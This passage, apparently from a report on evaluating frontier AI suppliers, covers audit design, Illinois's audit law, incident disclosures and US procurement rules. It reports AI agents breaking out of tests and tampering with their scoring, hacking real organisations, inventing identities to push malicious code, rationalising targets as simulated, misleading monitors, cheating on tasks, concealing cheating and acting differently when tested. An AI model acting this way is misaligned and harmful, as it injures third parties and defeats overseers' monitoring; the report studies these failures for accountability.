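| Overall risk | A named executive signed the risk assessment before release | The remaining risk is low |

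An accountant could check most of the claims in the middle column with some technical help. But the buyer usually wants to know about the claims in the right-hand column, and a careful supplier and a careless one might both do well on the middle column. To check the right-hand claims, the auditor has to design new tests, look for ways around the safeguards and interview people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and measures rather than confirm the ones the supplier selected.

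The form of the opinion should also change. "Fairly stated, in all material respects" implies a precision that nobody has about whether a model conceals abilities. An expert should instead give a best estimate, a range, the main reasons and any disagreement within the team, as METR did when it estimated Anthropic's rate of progress. Such judgements can be tested by giving two teams the same evidence and publishing how often they agree, which the proposal lists among its measures of audit quality.

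Some evidence may also change because an auditor is collecting it. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An auditor should therefore run some tests from accounts that look like ordinary customers'. This helps only partly, because a model may still recognise the test itself.

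### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

All this assumes the auditor reports what the evidence shows. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, so a strict auditor may lose the next contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of ending that dependence.

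The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of heavily polluting factories since 1996. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories hired and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

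The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 factories for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
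- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of these readings sat just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Better auditors do not seem to explain the change, since some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one.

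Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories, and the dirtiest had improved the most. Duflo and colleagues suggest that owners cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

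The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much random assignment or the common pool achieved alone. The researchers think the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the work still has a reason to invent readings, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe. The researchers also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in its own right.

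### How far the result carries over to AI

AI auditors probably face much the same temptation to please a client, but it is harder to catch them doing so. An engineer's chimney reading can be checked by a second engineer, who takes another with the same instrument and compares it with a legal limit. A second AI auditor can repeat the checks in the middle column of the table above, but may disagree in good faith with the first about those in the right column. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, whereas frontier AI has a handful of expert organisations with different specialities. Random assignment could send a biosecurity group to examine a supplier's internal agents, which would not be very useful.

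Repeat checks are the easiest part to copy. Suppose an auditor reports 40 record checks, five of which are false, and a second auditor repeats eight chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false result is

1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.69.

An auditor who cares about their reputation would hesitate at those odds. The second auditor would need the same confidential records, so the supplier has to agree to share them before the first audit starts.

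If 200 large customers split the cost of a $1 million AAL-2 audit, each would pay $5,000, probably less than many of them spend on a questionnaire. Brundage and colleagues list customers in regulated industries, insurers, regulators and an industry levy among the possible sources of funding, but do not choose between them. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the scheme closest to Gujarat's, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. The fee scheme would be opt-in, whereas the factories in Gujarat had no choice, and the suppliers that most need a strict auditor are the least likely to volunteer for one. A buyer could still treat a supplier's willingness to accept an assigned auditor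 as a good sign, since a careless supplier would have more to lose.

The factories also cleaned up because they feared the regulator. An honest report on an AI supplier will change the supplier's behaviour only if someone acts on it, and customers will have to do that until governments do.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first US state to require such audits. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and its group earned over $500 million in the previous year.

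Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the main terms. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The report must cover substantial compliance or material deviations, internal controls, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions.

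Lawyers describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) refers to compliance with the Act's obligations in general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) quotes the statute and limits the audit to the section on the developer's safety framework. The narrower reading seems more likely. The auditor would then mostly check whether a company follows a policy it wrote itself, which is easy to do if the policy is vague. Because the framework has to address catastrophic risk, the audit might not cover a model's tendency to invent a customer's words.

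Illinois's arrangements for hiring and paying auditors resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. The developer picks and pays the auditor. No one assigns auditors, pays them from a common pool or routinely repeats their checks. The published report should make lazy work easier to spot, but the developer makes the redactions, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for state officials to see the full text. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

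Even so, the law will for the first time give buyers a signed yearly report on whether each large supplier kept to its own framework. The first reports should appear in 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before then, and a buyer negotiating in 2027 can ask for its results. Other lawmakers are moving more slowly. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification, and a bipartisan draft in the US Congress would have the federal government license the organisations that do this verification.

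### Pilots, insurers and the supply of auditors

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing evaluators inside frontier AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the heads of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting such assessments. It recommends starting with how companies monitor and control their internal agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

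An auditor who sits among the staff can ask follow-up questions, and often learns more from them than from additional documents. But the auditor may also become friends with the staff, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would reduce that risk, but each new team would need weeks to learn how the company works. Amodei would let Anthropic redact proprietary and security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

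Insurers have a different reason to want good audits, because they pay when something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues describe a proposal by the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) for an underwriting standard under which insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Two of the proposal's authors work for AIUC. The company's AIUC-1 standard is for AI agents, which intermediaries often build on a supplier's model. A certificate may help a buyer assess the intermediary, but it is not an audit of the supplier's release gate. Insurance also works best for losses that happen often enough to price. Some insurers exclude AI risks from their policies, so a buyer should check what its own policy covers.

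The supply of auditors may be the tightest limit on independent audits. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff. If an AAL-2 audit took ten people six months, auditing twelve suppliers a year would take 60 person-years. A few hundred people could do that in principle, but most of them already have other work, and each audit needs the right mix of people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role.

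Requiring independence further reduces the number of possible auditors, because many people with the right skills own shares in a frontier AI company or have recently left one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let specialists with disclosed conflicts do narrow technical work. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that only audits frontier AI suppliers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and seven would be a large share of the world's frontier AI suppliers. Accounting firms have other income and plenty of staff, so partnerships between them and specialist evaluators seem the most likely way to meet the Illinois deadline.

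### Is it too early for a standard?

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the technology trade group CCIA has argued that no credible independent audit ecosystem exists yet. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier AI. A group of evaluation organisations has published AEF-1, which covers topics such as access, independence and disclosure but does not define what makes a model safe enough. A standard written in 2027 might require today's tests just as new models learn to recognise them. Suppliers would then train staff, and perhaps models, to pass the audit. If the law also creates more demand than good auditors can meet, worse auditors will take the remaining work, and the Delve allegations suggest what that might look like.

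These are good reasons not to standardise the right-hand column of the table of claims, but they apply much less to the middle column. An auditor could ask of any model, released in 2026 or 2030, whether a reviewer signed a test result before the first customer gained access. Auditors could agree now on how to define a release, which logs to keep and how to report an exception, and leave the choice of safety tests open. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose durable goals and methods that can change. They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when the supplier makes a material change to the model or its safeguards, and that a new body inspect auditors and have the power to revoke their accreditation.

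Waiting also delays the discovery of missing records, because auditors learn which ones are missing by asking for them. Suppliers that start keeping those records in 2028 will have no history to show. Auditors and suppliers would probably learn more from several trial attestations in 2027, each on one narrow claim, than from another year of drafting.

The harder problem is that buyers may read too much into the results. Financial auditors have struggled for decades with people who believe a clean opinion rules out fraud. A supplier with a clean opinion on its test dates will be tempted to advertise its models as independently audited for safety. The auditor can limit the damage by stating next to the opinion, in the same type size, that nobody assessed whether the tests were good enough.

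## Does a good process predict safe results?

An auditor can confirm that a supplier finished its tests before a release. Buyers value that assurance because they assume that suppliers with orderly processes release safer models. Nobody has properly tested this assumption for frontier AI, which has few suppliers, each disclosing different information. Researchers have had longer to study the same assumption in software and workplace safety.

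### What other industries found

The Capability Maturity Model gave researchers a process score to compare with results. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 software products from one large IT firm. Products built with more mature processes had higher quality. These processes took extra effort, but the higher quality saved more than they added, so the work took less time and effort overall. This is some evidence that a careful process need not slow a supplier down.

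All 30 products came from one firm, so differences between companies can't explain the result. But if the firm's later products were also its more mature ones, better tools or more experienced programmers could have raised their quality.

Buyers of frontier AI worry most about rare, severe failures, and a mature process might catch only the easy ones. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter examined 7,545 defects at a software firm and found that better processes made severe defects less likely. The benefit was greater in large or complex systems and smaller where requirements were ambiguous or incomplete. This finding is only partly encouraging for frontier AI, because a frontier model is extremely complex but nobody has written requirements for most of what customers will ask it to do.

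Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects in four organisations rated at the highest of the five maturity levels. Even there, their statistical models' predictions were off by about 12% on average for effort and development time, but by about 49% for the number of defects.

Workplace safety is a closer comparison because the result that matters is harm to people. OHSAS 18001 was a widely used standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required certain procedures but set no limit on bad results. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) matched OHSAS 18001 records from some of the world's largest certification companies with US government injury data, and found that certified workplaces were safer.

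*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock exchanges. It measured "abnormal" performance, meaning performance beyond what one would otherwise expect of such a firm. Safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved after certification. The gains were larger in complex operations and in tightly coupled ones, where a fault at one step quickly affects the next.

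The rise in sales and profits is a reason for some suspicion. A safety certificate may win customers, but good managers also raise sales, prevent injuries and apply for certificates, and they might have prevented the same injuries without one. Suppose 40 of 100 firms are careful and have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, while the other 60 have 4. If 30 careful firms and 15 careless ones get certified, the average injury rates are

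certified: (30 × 2 + 15 × 4) / 45 ≈ 2.7

uncertified: (10 × 2 + 45 × 4) / 55 ≈ 3.6

The certified firms have about 27% fewer injuries, but the certificate did not cause the difference. Simple comparisons of certified and uncertified workplaces are the most likely to mistake such a difference for an effect of the certificate. Lo and colleagues reduce this risk by looking at changes after certification, but a new management team could improve safety and apply for the certificate in the same year.

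A buyer who only wants to pick the safer firm can use the certificate even if getting certified doesn't make firms safer. But once every large customer demands one, careless firms will get it too, and unless getting certified makes them safer, the certificate will no longer help buyers pick the safer firm. A maturity score for AI suppliers could lose its value in the same way if buyers made level 3 a condition of bidding.

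### Training a model on bad exercises

Anthropic has run an experiment on one part of the process, the quality control of training exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how staff trained a model on 80 real exercises that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models misbehaved as much.

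This experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between suppliers, because the flawed exercises were the main difference. But it doesn't measure how large the effect is in practice, because real training also includes sound exercises. When Anthropic froze changes to its exercises for about a month in April 2026, it flagged just over 10% of them. A buyer therefore can't use the experiment to work out how much safer a model becomes if the supplier catches nine in ten flawed exercises instead of seven.

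Anthropic also admits that its checks sometimes failed for ordinary reasons. Automated monitors flagged flawed exercises, and human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. An auditor who only confirmed that someone had reviewed each flag would have approved this control.

### OpenAI's late discoveries

A careful supplier can be unlucky, so how it handles an incident is usually better evidence about its process than the incident itself. The buyer should find out who detected the problem, how soon the people affected heard about it, whether the supplier found a cause, and what it changed.

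OpenAI introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally after its models compromised parts of Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In September it published those six cases, the first under a new disclosure framework. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also warned over 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents by 26 September.

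One agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

A delay of about three months could mean that OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach, or that someone at OpenAI knew but the news did not reach the right people. A buyer can tell which only by asking for the dates of both the first internal alert and the notice. Either way, a hospital whose records were involved would have spent the winter unable to protect anyone, which is a reason to settle the terms of incident notice in the contract.

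The new framework is a clear improvement, and the published cases are evidence that staff are using it. But they don't yet show that OpenAI finds incidents sooner, because most of them happened before the framework existed. In 2027, a buyer could check by comparing how quickly OpenAI detected incidents before and after September 2026.

### How Anthropic changed its account

OpenAI's 21 July disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. An outside partner had built the exercises, which were meant to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed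 the intrusions.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The July review had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

A buyer can compare the delays at Anthropic with those at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also had an incident that July.

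| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to publication | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: first three | About three months for the earliest | 6 days | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic: the fourth | About seven months | About a month | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR |
| AISI: test of Mythos 5 and other models | 3 days | 7 days | General security monitoring |

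Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after finding the first incidents, though it took much longer to find them. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic had to revise its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with edits that made it clearer the targets were real. Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever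 way let the task continue. It found no single root cause for that habit.

Anthropic also admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and at launch it had described Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour as low. It had followed its release process as designed, with tests, a system card and a decision. But the tests did not include the kind of exercise that caused the trouble, which had some signs that it was real, others that it was not, and no permitted solution.

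The company has since added such a test, tightened its rules for outside partners and built monitors that can block an action before it happens. When it tested its monitors on the old incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

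### The British test of Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the suppliers' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had the same set-up.

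AISI openly acknowledged faults in its own process. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Some of its instructions also misled the agent into treating the exercise as unsolvable within its scope. An evaluator's process can be immature too, which matters to buyers who rely on outside evaluators.

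Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These are not reliable scores for the two suppliers, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of the models' behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other suppliers' models, so one company's poor process can't be the whole explanation.

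Newer Claude models did better in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because their training improved or because they more often realise that someone is testing them.

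The disagreement matters to a buyer because only better training would mean that Anthropic's process had corrected the fault. Anthropic's own results don't settle it, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Nobody knows how they would have acted on a real network. Tests that a model can't distinguish from real work would help, as would a year of monitoring records from customers.

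An early check by AISI, the evaluator that had seen the worst behaviour, would also have helped. But Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. There may be a good reason, such as the pause in outside hacking tests that summer, and a buyer should ask why.

### A shared weakness and a federal inquiry

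Meta also disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, and the model used that access to exploit a weakness at another company. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave companies very low scores for looking for unknown risks and for measures against a model that escapes control. These scores are weak evidence that a process assessment could have predicted the incidents of summer 2026, even though they seem to match them closely in hindsight. The study found low scores nearly everywhere, so one of them would have matched almost any accident. Its two top-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, went on to disclose the most serious incidents, but they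 also build some of the most capable models and test them heavily, which gives them more opportunities for incidents than a smaller company has.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands.

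A buyer shouldn't lower a supplier's score just because the FTC has opened an inquiry, since that doesn't establish that the supplier did anything wrong. The inquiry may eventually produce excellent evidence, because the FTC can demand records that no customer could obtain and compare them with the company's public statements. Until then, a buyer can ask the supplier which products and public statements the inquiry covers.

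### Comparing company grades with models' behaviour

On 1 December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

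These results came after the Future of Life Institute graded the companies in July 2026, so they allow a rough test of whether the grades predict anything.

| Company | Institute's overall grade, July 2026 | Cheating rates in Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
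| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

If each company is ranked by its best model in the table, the order matches the grades except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. This could be chance, because four of the 24 possible rankings of four companies match the grades at least this closely. Two unrelated rankings would therefore agree this well one time in six.

The result also depends on the choice of model. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and ranking Google DeepMind by Flash would put it below xAI. A company-level grade is the same for both Gemini models, so it doesn't show buyers that a cheaper or older model may cheat more. Buyers need results for the exact model and should ask the supplier whether all its models go through the same release gate.

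Another test gave a different order. In AISI's hacking exercises in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The 3.5-percentage-point gap has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 7.5, so chance could explain it. AISI also tested older models on a different kind of task. Both sets of results can be right, and a company's results can change over time.

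A supplier that counts misbehaviour from its agents' own reports will miss a good deal of it. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Why the more careful supplier can look worse

The number of incidents a supplier reports depends on three things:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

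Suppose one supplier has 40 incidents in a year, detects 80% of them and discloses all those it detects, so it reports 32. Another has 100 incidents, detects 20% and discloses half of those, so it reports 10. A buyer who chooses the supplier with fewer reported incidents will choose the one that had two and a half times as many.

In 2026, OpenAI published 19 cases and warned over 100 organisations, yet its newest models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. Improvements to the models since the summer could explain part of this contrast, as could differences between a benchmark and live use. Suppliers that published nothing comparable have not shown that they had fewer incidents.

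Buyers can reduce the problem by asking for measures that improve when a supplier searches harder. One is the share of incidents found internally, but it can mislead on its own because victims may not notice an incident either. Anthropic's staff found all four of its incidents, but one had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Buyers should therefore also ask how long each incident went undetected.

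Buyers should measure time to disclosure separately for the people affected and for the public. A supplier can make both times look shorter by counting from the end of its investigation, so buyers should count from the first alert in its logs. Hurried reports can also contain errors. Anthropic attributes those in its July account partly to its wish to disclose quickly. If buyers punish corrections, suppliers will publish later or write less, so buyers should give some credit to a supplier that corrects a hurried first report.

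None of these figures reveals how many incidents everyone missed, but a second search can give an estimate. Suppose a supplier's monitoring finds 30 incidents in a set of logs. An auditor searches the same logs without seeing the supplier's list and finds 20, of which 15 are on it. The supplier caught 15 of the auditor's 20, or 75%, so the estimated total is

30 / 0.75 = 40

and about 40 − (30 + 20 − 15) = 5 incidents escaped both searches. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake.

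The estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same kinds of incident. Anthropic used Claude in both its July search and the wider one, and it knows that a model's reasoning can lead a monitor not to raise an alarm. A second search should therefore use different tools and preferably involve people who don't work for the supplier.

Good reporting shouldn't excuse every incident. If a supplier's model leaks patients' records, the hospital has been harmed even if the supplier tells it promptly. A buyer can score the supplier's detection and disclosure on every incident, and separately mark the supplier down when the harm was severe and avoidable or when a fault returns after the supplier reported it fixed.

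## How do governments assess suppliers before they buy?

Most customers learn about a supplier's incidents only from the supplier or the press, but government specialists can test a model before its public release, and officials with security clearances can read evidence that a supplier couldn't show a hospital or a bank. A government can also write standard terms for hundreds of agencies and refuse a supplier across a whole administration.

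The office that signs the contract may benefit little from these powers, because testers, intelligence officials and contracting officers usually work in different departments. Governments also don't always learn of problems quickly, as Australia found with the Medicare breach.

### American buying rules in late 2026

US agencies buy AI under memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. M-25-22 covers AI purchases, and M-26-04 adds conditions for large language models, including the frontier models in this market. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has its own AI clause. Cloud services also go through FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks their security.

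| Rule | What the supplier provides | Main concern | Anything on development and release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 (April 2025) | Contract commitments on government data, switching to other suppliers, performance monitoring and new AI features | Competition, data and performance | Notice of new features, but not how the supplier approved them |
| M-26-04 (December 2025) | At least a usage policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to send feedback | Truthfulness and neutrality | Only what the card happens to include |
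| GSA clause (October 2026) | Notice of violations and of some harmful changes; proof of compliance; neutrality documents on request | Data and neutrality | Yes, on changes after release |
| FedRAMP | Security documents, an outside assessor's test results and continuing reports | Security | Approval of changes to the cloud service, but not whether a model is ready |
| Executive Order 14434 (September 2026) | Nothing | Official terminology | No |

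M-26-04, the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), implements an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". Agencies must write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into every new solicitation for a large language model. Where practicable, they should also add them to existing contracts, no later than before extending them. The memorandum exempts models on national security systems, open-source models and contractors' incidental use, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

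An agency that asks for a system card to check neutrality can also use it to check whether the supplier tested the version on sale. That would be grade C evidence, and the agency would still have to ask who approved the release. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that the budget office discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Agencies should still be able to ask for gate records, which can show how a supplier makes decisions without revealing how to build its model.

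On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon gave its buyers templates for applying the memorandum. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes standard wording for solicitations and contracts, and a form for choosing which documents to demand. In the guidance, the Pentagon accepts that contractors further from the original developer will usually have less information. That is realistic, but it means an office buying through two intermediaries may settle for the least documentation.

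### GSA's clause on harmful changes

The GSA clause comes closest to addressing release discipline. It took effect on 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from the agency's regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking. A contractor has seven calendar days to report a change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government may run automated tests of the model, including for safety, and may suspend its use at any time.

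These rights are valuable, but they apply mostly after a change has gone live. If an update is as short-lived as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, an agency might receive notice only after the update is gone. A supplier also can't report a decline that it hasn't noticed. An agency that wants better warning should ask which tests the supplier runs before each update and rerun a few of its own tests.

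*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that contractors must report material violations of the clause within 72 hours and show that they vetted their subcontractors. But the clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data. If an intermediary runs a frontier model entirely on a cloud company's machines, and the supplier that trained the model never receives the agency's data, that supplier may not count as a subcontractor, even though it is the only firm with release gates to examine. Nvidia had argued for basing obligations on who handles the data rather than who built the model. That approach makes sense for protecting confidentiality, but it is a poor way to find out who tested the model.

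The neutrality terms are shorter than in earlier drafts but still vague. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’* that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, thought the changes reflected how unworkable the original neutrality requirement was, technically and contractually. An auditor would also struggle with the phrase, since two honest testers could apply it to the same answers and disagree. An auditor could much more easily check whether a supplier gave notice within seven days.

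### FedRAMP and Executive Order 14434

FedRAMP provides the strongest evidence of the five. An outside assessor tests a cloud service against a federal catalogue of security controls, such as those for access, encryption and logging, and the supplier keeps reporting afterwards. This can support a grade of B or even A for claims about security. But like a SOC 2 report, a FedRAMP authorisation is little evidence of whether a model was ready, and a service can keep its authorisation while its models change.

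Executive Order 14434, of 29 September 2026, replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in new federal documents, and the OCC's examiner framework already uses the new term. The order doesn't oblige suppliers to disclose anything. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, another Wiley alert, explains that existing contracts and regulations keep their wording, and that the president's science adviser must propose a new legal definition. Until then, the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI. Contracting officers should define the product in the contract, which may otherwise refer to "SI" while state laws and technical standards refer to "AI".

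A supplier could meet all five sets of requirements without showing an agency any record of a release decision. Agencies can ask for such records in their own solicitations, but only if the contracting officer thinks to do so.

### Britain and Canada

British departments buy under the Procurement Act 2023, which covers purchases of every kind. The Cabinet Office's February 2025 guidance on AI in procurement offers sample questions about whether bidders used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to deliver the service. Central departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools, such as those that significantly influence decisions about the public. These rules let citizens see where the government uses a model, but they don't establish how its supplier decided the model was ready.

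The British Act also lets a minister put a supplier on a central debarment list. The minister must first investigate and notify the supplier, which can challenge the decision in court. British departments therefore have a set procedure for excluding a supplier for national security reasons. This matters because lack of notice became a central complaint in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Canada begins with how a system will be used. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit. A department completes an impact assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including outside review. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it when needed for an audit, investigation or court case.

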